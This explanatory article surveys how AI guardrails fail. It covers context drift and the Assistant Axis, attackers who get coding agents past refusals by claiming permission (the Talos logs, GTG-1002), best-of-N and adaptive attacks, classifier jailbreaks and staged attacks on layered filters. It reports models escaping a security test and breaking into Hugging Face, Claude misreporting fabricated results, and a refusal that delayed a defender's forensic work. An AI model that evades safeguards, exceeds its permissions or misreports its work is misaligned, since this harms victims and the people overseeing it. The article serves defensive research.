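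About a week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. The reasoning model presumably still receives the whole conversation, so switching helps only if its safeguards weaken less over long conversations. OpenAI also said it was working to keep safeguards reliable across separate conversations, so that a person who expressed suicidal intent in one would still get an appropriate response in the next.

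The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer, more difficult conversations. The meaning of this figure depends on whether OpenAI counted individual answers or whole conversations. If 95% of individual answers were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive answers would contain at least one bad answer about 64% of the time. If OpenAI counted whole conversations, a 95% rate would mean that only 5% of them were unacceptable.

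### What OpenAI measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change, announced in May, in which a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. The company also trained ChatGPT to recognize when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request.

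OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI gives no starting rates, but if a 50% improvement means that the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, since the new one can't exceed 100%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier claim of 95% reliability, because OpenAI built the 2026 tests around especially difficult cases. But it does mean that we can't infer much from either figure about the failure rate in ordinary long conversations.

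In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary could affect later conversations, such as by making ChatGPT treat a harmless request as a sign of danger. In OpenAI's tests of everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

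These tests mostly measured whether ChatGPT used earlier warning signs. Context drift is a somewhat different failure, in which the model becomes less strict even though it has all the information it needs. A tester could measure drift directly by sending the same sensitive message after 2, 50 and 200 harmless turns and comparing the answers. The message would have the same meaning each time, so any decline in strictness would be due to what came before it.

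### Why a model might drift

One possible cause is that developers teach refusals mainly with short conversations. A conversation of several hundred turns would then be unlike the training data, and the model's refusals may not generalize to it. OpenAI's observation that safeguards are more reliable in "common, short exchanges" fits this explanation, but it also fits several others.

Earlier turns may also act as examples, because language models pick up patterns from the text in front of them. A model that has already given several slightly inappropriate answers may give more. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, could have a similar effect. Training often rewards answers that people like, and in a long conversation a model may go along with a user's beliefs or hopelessness instead of questioning them. OpenAI lists sycophancy among the problems it is working on, but that isn't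 evidence that it weakens guardrails over a conversation.

Early instructions may also lose influence as other text accumulates. A 500-token system prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token conversation but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token one. All of these explanations are hypotheses, and more than one could be true.

Another explanation, which researchers have tested more directly, is that the model shifts away from its usual persona. Before developers train it as an assistant, a language model can imitate many kinds of character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether long conversations move a model away from the assistant character and towards others. The study used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

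The team instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its average activations for each role. It then subtracted the average across the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The result, *v*, is a direction in the model's activations that Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis. An answer's position along it indicates how closely the model is behaving like its usual self. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that told the model to adopt a persona, so the axis also has some effect on behaviour.

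To study drift, the team had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual persona when the topic was coding or writing. They drifted much further from it when a simulated user described emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature and self-awareness. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

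The model's persona seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and less on a steady drift over the conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. However, a person's messages may themselves become more emotional as a conversation goes on.

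### How well the persona explanation holds up

Length alone can't explain the drift in this experiment, because coding conversations with the same 15-turn limit hardly drifted. Fading early instructions can't explain it either, since the models had no system prompt. Both might still matter in real products, where system prompts are normal and conversations can run to hundreds of turns.

One case study also counts against the idea that a model keeps complying because it complied earlier. The team told Qwen to play a criminal character, and it answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its position on the axis returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. If Qwen had simply treated its earlier answers as examples to follow, it should have kept complying. But this was one conversation with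 one model, and Qwen still complied in the other half of the runs.

Lu and colleagues tested the link between persona and harm with two-turn conversations. The first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and the second asked for something harmful. Models further from the assistant end of the axis gave harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The role itself also matters, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

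The team's remedy, activation capping, prevents the activations from moving too far from the assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is its position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of *v* to raise the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

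Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of general ability. The team picked the best settings using those same tests, so the result may be slightly overstated. The harmful answers came from persona jailbreaks, which are deliberate attacks, rather than conversations that drifted naturally.

The evidence on natural drift comes from a few case studies. In one, Llama talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, moved away from its usual persona, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, the model behaved better. A replay can't show how a person would have responded to the better answers, or whether the model would have stayed stable over weeks of conversation. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so a business using a closed model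 through its developer's service can't add it on its own.

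## Requests whose harm depends on who is asking

A nurse and a poisoner can both ask what dose of a medicine is dangerous, possibly in exactly the same words. A security tester and a criminal can both ask for code that exploits a known flaw in a web server. Requests like these are called dual-use. Even a filter that interprets the text correctly can't determine from it whether to block the request, because the harm depends on who is asking and why.

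### Why identical requests get identical scores

Suppose a gym's chatbot receives the message "I've lost my locker key. How do I open the lock?" 1,000 times in a year, 990 times from the people renting the lockers and 10 times from thieves. Any filter that reads only the message must give all 1,000 the same score. If the score is below the blocking threshold, the chatbot helps 10 thieves, and if it is above, the chatbot turns away 990 customers. No such filter can make fewer than 10 errors, and blocking half of the messages at random would cause about 500.

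In general, if *P(x)* is the share of all messages that consist of text *x*, and *q(x)* is the share of people sending that text who mean harm, the lowest possible error rate is

$$E_{\min} = \sum_x P(x)\,\min\big(q(x),\; 1-q(x)\big)$$

Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. For the gym it is 1%. A larger filter or more training data can bring the error rate closer to this minimum but never below it.

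The two kinds of error rarely matter equally. If the gym considers helping a thief 200 times as bad as refusing a customer, then over 1,000 requests, helping everyone does 2,000 units of harm and refusing everyone does 990. The gym should then refuse everyone, even though 99% of the people asking are honest. This is one reason developers deliberately over-block in the most dangerous fields.

Information from outside the text can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the gym checks each sender against its rental records, which confirm 985 of the honest customers and one thief with a stolen membership card. If the chatbot helps only confirmed customers, it makes six errors instead of ten, and the total harm from errors falls from 990 units to 205.

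Adding "it's my locker" to the message doesn't have the same effect, because anyone can type it. The phrase might be a weak sign of honesty at first, but thieves would start using it once they learned it worked. If every thief used it and only a fifth of customers did, it would be evidence of theft.

### What attackers typed

Attackers do rely on such claims. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' computers. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

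Talos calls the collection "significant" but doesn't give the number of logs or attackers. Its case studies include people who wrote in French, Turkish, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, and a fraudster who was probably Russian. One case is based on 64 sessions, another on five, and a third on two very long ones.

Attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Claiming to own the target often worked, as did describing the task as part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a company's offer to pay outsiders who report flaws). Some attackers stored a general claim of permission in the program's memory so that it applied to later sessions. Others split the work across sessions or described it in neutral terms.

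Some of these failures were avoidable because the logs contained evidence against the attacker's story. One man wanted to send "account update" emails to people who had never opened an account. The model objected until he claimed that the recipients were all former users. It then dropped its objection and made up an explanation for why the address lists had other companies' names on them. Another user claimed to be testing the defences of a home network, but seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to resist only after it had written the basic attack tool. A more careful model could have caught these contradictions, but that care would not have helped if the attackers had told consistent stories.

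In some of the logs, the model asked for proof, such as a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. A link can provide outside information if the model checks that the target company published the page, but the user could have forged a written agreement pasted into the chat. The models were also inconsistent. One refused to run an exploit without written authorization, but in other conversations with the same operator, a short claim to own the site was enough to get help with password attacks.

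Even with the logs and often the resulting files, Talos analysts found it difficult to tell whether some users were working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. A filter that has only a single prompt is unlikely to do better. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professional security testers.

### What the logs leave out

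These logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so they leave out more careful attackers, who may be more likely to use technical tricks. The logs also come from software on the attackers' own machines, so they may include few web browser conversations. Anyone who gave up after an immediate refusal would have left little for Talos to find.

Talos chose its case studies to show a range of activity and doesn't count how many claims of permission failed. The logs therefore can't show how often such claims work, or whether they work better on one company's models than another's. The absence of ciphers also doesn't mean that guardrails can handle them. An attacker has no reason to use a cipher while a plain claim works, but might try one if models stopped accepting claims.

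### An espionage campaign presented as testing

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes more organized attackers using a similar cover story. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

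The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the individual instances couldn't see the wider plan, so they had little evidence to contradict the cover story.

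Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at up to several operations per second. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent ten days investigating and banning accounts. Claude also hindered the operators by exaggerating its findings and sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Outsiders can't verify this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical indicators, such as network addresses or code samples, that other security teams could look for in their records. It gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and it based its 80% to 90% estimate on activity data that only it has. Anthropic, which sells AI, also ends the report by arguing that defenders should use it more.

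Talos provides separate evidence that dividing the work can succeed, although it doesn't confirm the details of GTG-1002. One of its cases is Hephaestus, a toolkit with more than a dozen specialized AI agents, each handling part of an attack. Hephaestus's operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

### Checking the person as well as the prompt

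Verified access programmes give a system information that isn't in the prompt. The developer checks who a user is and then relaxes some guardrails for that account. OpenAI introduced such a programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that the same prompt gets different results at different access levels. When a user asks for code to demonstrate a published software flaw, the standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses or a filter flags the chat. With trusted access, the model writes the code. If the user then asks to try it on a live website, the trusted-access version declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, builds a tool to do so.

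Nothing in the second prompt shows that the website's owner has agreed to the test. Identity checks can establish who the user is, but a real security professional can still attack a system without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorized.

Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three in October 2026. The table is based on Anthropic's support page *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

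| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

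Extortion and denial-of-service attacks are forbidden at every level. Even for approved users, the guardrails may block permitted work. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity guardrails, so it does not help a nurse or a biologist.

Some figures show how much defenders use these programmes. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Two EU bodies also used several companies' models to review 27 software projects, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential flaws they assessed.

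These figures are some evidence that verified users do useful work. They don't measure how many legitimate applicants the companies rejected, how many verified users misused their access, or whether attackers found it harder to get help.

Verified access also depends on how the standard model treats people who haven't applied for it. An attacker doesn't need to pass an identity check if simply claiming permission works on an ordinary account, as it often did in the Talos logs. Verification is therefore worthwhile only if the standard model ignores such claims for the riskiest work, which means refusing more people who are telling the truth.

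### Permissions and account history

Businesses that build products on a language model can check users' permissions outside the conversation. For example, a hospital could put its dosing tool behind the staff login. Access would then depend on the hospital's records, so a poisoner couldn't get it by claiming to be a nurse. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a blog post by a consultancy that sells this kind of work, recommends checking permission in a separate system and limiting what the model can do if someone persuades it to misbehave.

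This is probably the most reliable remedy where it applies, because the model can't grant access it doesn't have. But it protects only systems the business controls. GTG-1002 used its own tools against other organizations, so there was no hospital-style login between Claude and the targets.

A developer could instead ask users to prove they control the system they want to test. When customers link a cloud account, Anthropic already has them run a command that only an administrator can run. This shows that they control the account through which they use Claude, but not that they control a website they want to attack. Extending the check to targets would help when companies test their own systems, but it would be awkward for consultants and bug bounty hunters, who have permission to test systems they don't control.

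Reviewing an account's activity across sessions can reveal patterns that no single prompt contains. An account that scans one network may belong to a security tester, but that is much less likely if it attacks 30 unrelated organizations at several operations per second. This kind of review seems to have exposed GTG-1002, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Attackers can also make such patterns harder to spot by spreading the work over several accounts.

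### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

These checks require users to give up some privacy. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI's identity check uses a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes. Anthropic may ask individuals for a live selfie as well as an ID. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data, which could be a problem for security teams that handle confidential material. Some organizations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control.

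Verification can leave honest people worse off if they can't pass it. In the gym example, the gym can't confirm 14 people from its records, of whom nine are thieves and five are honest customers. Thieves made up 1% of the whole group before the check but make up 64% of the unconfirmed people, so the gym now has more reason to refuse those five customers. A security researcher without the right documents is in much the same position.

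Some exclusions are deliberate. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organization, including the laws of the country where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police agencies as customers. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in April that it isn't appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

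Guardrails can also delay legitimate users when they most need help. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Cisco Talos, the main cloud model Hugging Face used refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the company's response. Even a two-day review of an access request is too slow during a break-in, so defenders have to apply in advance. Similar complaints arose in a dispute over Claude Fable 5's limits on defensive security work.

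Attackers may have an easier alternative in open models with the guardrails removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use these models. In one of the Talos cases, an attacker whose first model resisted switched to an uncensored one, which did the work.

Stolen accounts are another weakness, because a system that grants access based on the account also grants it to anyone who steals that account. Some of the attackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using stolen corporate accounts, and a verified account would be even more valuable. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device since September 2026. Such passkeys make it much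 harder to steal a login through a fake website, but they don't stop a dishonest employee or someone who has taken over a computer that is already logged in.

A well-funded group could also apply under a false identity. GTG-1002's operators only had to claim that they worked for security firms. Under Anthropic's current rules for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without stronger credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An intelligence agency could probably arrange that, but it would take time and leave records that investigators could follow.

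## Repeated attempts and layered defences

An attacker who gets a refusal can usually try again. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually answered.

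Even a guardrail that rarely fails can lose to this kind of persistence. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. If *p* is 1%, 100 attempts all fail only 37% of the time, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

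If a developer improves the guardrail so that *p* falls tenfold to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance. That may discourage a person typing by hand, but a program can easily send 1,000 prompts. To keep the attacker's chance below 1% over 10,000 attempts, *p* would have to be about one in a million.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Attempts at the same request have a lot in common, so if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. In an extreme case, a model always answers one of a tester's 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 99. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, the tester still has an answer to only one of them.

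Most real cases fall somewhere between this example and the formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and two numbers, α and β, set its shape. After a large number of attempts *N* at each request, the share of requests that have produced at least one harmful answer is approximately

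$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The fraction is a constant (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers). The exponent α controls how quickly the success rate grows. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts help less. The table compares two invented cases, both with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. In the second, α is 0.1 and β is 9.9.

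| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances vary between requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Variation between requests makes the curve much flatter, but it keeps rising. In the second case, with each tenfold increase beyond 100 attempts, about a fifth of the requests that had failed until then succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes similar slow growth in earlier studies of jailbreaks and maths problems.

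Feng and colleagues use this pattern to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. To estimate the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts, they multiply the share unbroken after $n$ attempts by $(n/N)^\alpha$. In the example, 78% are unbroken after 100 attempts, and multiplying by 0.79 gives 62% after 1,000, close to the table's 63%. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

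A test with one attempt per request can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

In their model, each request's chance of success is assumed to stay the same across attempts. A real attacker may learn from each refusal and become more likely to succeed, or may lose the account and have to stop.

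### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

Many developers test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the developer can train the defence on similar attacks, and a good score is then weak evidence that it will stop attacks that aren't on the list. An adaptive attack, by contrast, changes in response to what the defence does.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to retest 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the original evaluations, attacks had reported success rates near zero against most of the defences. For example, the rate was 2% against Meta SecAlign on a standard prompt injection benchmark, and Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. Using the same benchmark's fixed attacks, the team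 measured rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The table shows how often the adaptive attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Approach | Test cases in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 96% to 98% |
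| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Separate filter | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter | over 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate filter | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks outside text with a hidden task | 100% |
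| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The defences were tested differently, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while every scenario was broken by at least one participant. The participants' 100% success rate therefore partly reflects how many people were trying.

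These results come from tests with a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. When they tested filters, the automated attack could also see each filter's confidence score, which products usually hide. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but found that combining several filters didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

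Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can get past them. The proof does not show how to find that prompt, and the search could take an hour or a century. Vassilev aims to make the search require more resources than attackers have.

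### The cost of breaking two deployed classifiers

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers, and for the input classifier that OpenAI used with GPT-5. The only feedback the attack needed was whether the classifier had blocked each query.

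Breaking Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries and $330, and breaking OpenAI's took about 800,000 queries and $210. The jailbreaks also worked on questions about biological misuse that AISI hadn't used to develop them. More than 3,700 hours of human attacks on Anthropic's system had previously produced only one complete success.

The prices alone are misleading because they leave out months of research and development. AISI says a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. It also notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. AISI withheld some details of the method, and both companies have added specific countermeasures.

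AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after repeated flags. Suppose a company bans an account after 100 blocked queries, and the classifier blocks half of the attacker's queries. Sending 660,000 queries would then use up 3,300 accounts, and getting that many could be much harder than paying $330.

### Monitoring traffic in batches

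AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one separately. This could detect the attack because its search for weaknesses takes hundreds of thousands of queries. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop the attack, since the same method can search for weaknesses in an improved classifier.

A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges would flag a harmless account with 1,000 exchanges 0.5 times on average. If these errors were independent, only about one such account in six billion would get ten or more flags. A company could treat ten flags as strong evidence of an attack, even though each flag alone means little.

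False flags cluster on particular users. If a filter wrongly blocks one in 20 chemistry questions, a student who asks 1,000 of them will get about 50 false flags. Monitoring therefore has to consider other signals besides the number of flags, such as how many queries a user sends and how similar they are. It also has to link accounts, since an attacker can split the work across several.

Bans also affect how much protection a company gets from making attackers repeat their work. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that serious cyberattacks need dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and argues that the attacker's effort would rise "exponentially" if each turn needed a separate jailbreak. Whether it does depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 50 turns and each jailbreak works half the time. An attacker who can retry each failed turn needs about 100 attempts.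 If any failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is about one in a quadrillion.

Providers rarely ban an attacker after one failed attempt, so the effort an attack takes probably lies between these extremes. A universal jailbreak removes most of that effort, because the attacker can reuse it on every turn.

### When layers miss the same requests

Developers often use several layers of defence so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, the first filter misses 100. If the second filter's errors are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and 10 get through, or 1%. If the second filter instead misses half of those 100, 50 get through, or 5%.

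Testing each filter separately can't distinguish these cases, because each filter misses 10% in both. The difference grows when an attacker keeps trying. By the simple formula, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once against a 1% miss rate, and a 64% chance against a 5% miss rate.

Filters that share training data or an underlying model are likely to misclassify the same unusual text, so their errors overlap. Attackers also look specifically for prompts that get past every layer, so ordinary tests may underestimate this overlap.

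OpenAI tries to reduce the overlap by training GPT-5.6 to refuse biological requests separately from training its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Readers can check how much overlap can remain within a single layer, because the system card gives the detection rates of OpenAI's monitoring system for prompts, for answers and overall. The table converts these into miss rates and adds the rate expected if the errors were independent.

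| Share of high-risk test cases missed | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking prompts | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Checking answers | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Both, if errors were independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Overall, as measured | 5.2% | 19.4% |

Of the cases the prompt check missed, the answer check also missed 42% in biology and 77% in cybersecurity, assuming that the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it and that all the figures cover the same cases. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the answer check raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

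Some overlap is unsurprising, because both checks belong to the same monitoring system. The figures don't show how much the monitor's errors overlap with the main model's failures to refuse, which is the overlap OpenAI was trying to reduce. OpenAI also chose difficult test cases, so the miss rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. Pairing a text classifier with a linear probe may work better than pairing it with another text classifier, since Anthropic found that the classifier and probe made less similar errors.

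### Defeating layers one at a time

Even layers with independent errors offer less protection if an attacker can work on them separately. Suppose a system has three layers, and a random attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past each. An attacker who has to beat all three at once needs about a billion attempts on average. That falls to about 3,000 if the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt and can keep what worked against the earlier layers.

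In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on a system they built from open models. It had a main model, an input classifier and an output classifier. The thresholds favoured the defence because they were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless queries, far too many for most products. An existing jailbreak method, with 40 attempts per request, got no fully harmful answers to a set of clearly harmful requests. A staged attack that targeted the layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of those requests.

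The layers still gave some protection. The staged attack succeeded against the full system on a smaller share of requests than the existing method had when there were no classifiers. Getting past the filters this way also sometimes made the main model's answers less helpful or less relevant.

In another test, McKenzie and colleagues developed their attack on a substitute system and then used it on the target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. They describe this as an attack with no access to the target, but to save time they chose their best candidates by testing them on the target's individual components. A real attacker without that access might do worse. The researchers also say this version wouldn't work against classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's do.

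They recommend several changes to make staged attacks harder:

- Don't reveal which layer blocked a request. At the time of the study, Claude Opus 4 disclosed this directly, and attackers could work it out for GPT-5.
- Make all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
- Run every stage even after an early one flags the request, so that response times don't reveal where the block happened.
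- Restrict access to the filters and to closely related models, so that attackers can't practise on them.
- Build filters that differ from models an attacker could obtain, for instance by training them on private data.

The first two changes make refusals less informative for honest users, who may want to know whether to rephrase a question or apply for special access. Running every stage on blocked requests should cost little, because a usable filter blocks few requests. Hiding whether a cascade had sent an exchange to its second stage would cost much more, because a cascade saves money by skipping that stage for most traffic.

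Batch-level monitoring would help less against an attacker who practises on a similar system than against one who practises on the target. McKenzie and colleagues transferred an attack from the substitute system that needed only 40 queries per request on the target. Restricting access to similar filters is therefore a useful addition to monitoring.

### How much harder attacks have become

Some guardrails now take experts much longer to break. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes on the first system, but needed more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

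It also reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Both findings can be true, because one measures effort and the other only whether an attack eventually succeeded. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break could be valuable to a developer who wants to stop amateurs. It is much less useful against a well-funded group, especially if someone publishes the jailbreak afterwards.

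The 40-fold increase comes from only two systems and one heavily defended subject. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models are only slightly harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. A company therefore can't count on its next model being safer just because it is more capable.

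More recently, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder. That is close to the earlier figure for biology, but the subjects differ, so it doesn't show whether progress has stopped.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a July press release from the nonprofit where several *STACK* researchers work, reports much larger differences between companies. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of $14,200.

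FAR.AI calls its test "a floor, not a ceiling", because it used only known techniques. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card says that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, which may partly explain FAR.AI's result, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model.

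## What happens when a bypass is patched

When someone finds a way past the guardrails of a released product, the developer usually tries to close the gap while people go on using it. A safety filter lets some harmful requests through because it scores them too low. The developer can't fix this by rewriting a few faulty lines of code, as in ordinary software, and has to raise those scores without making correct scores wrong.

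### From report to patch

The developer first has to hear about the bypass. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that companies can't find and fix such weaknesses at scale unless they give outside researchers effective ways to report them.

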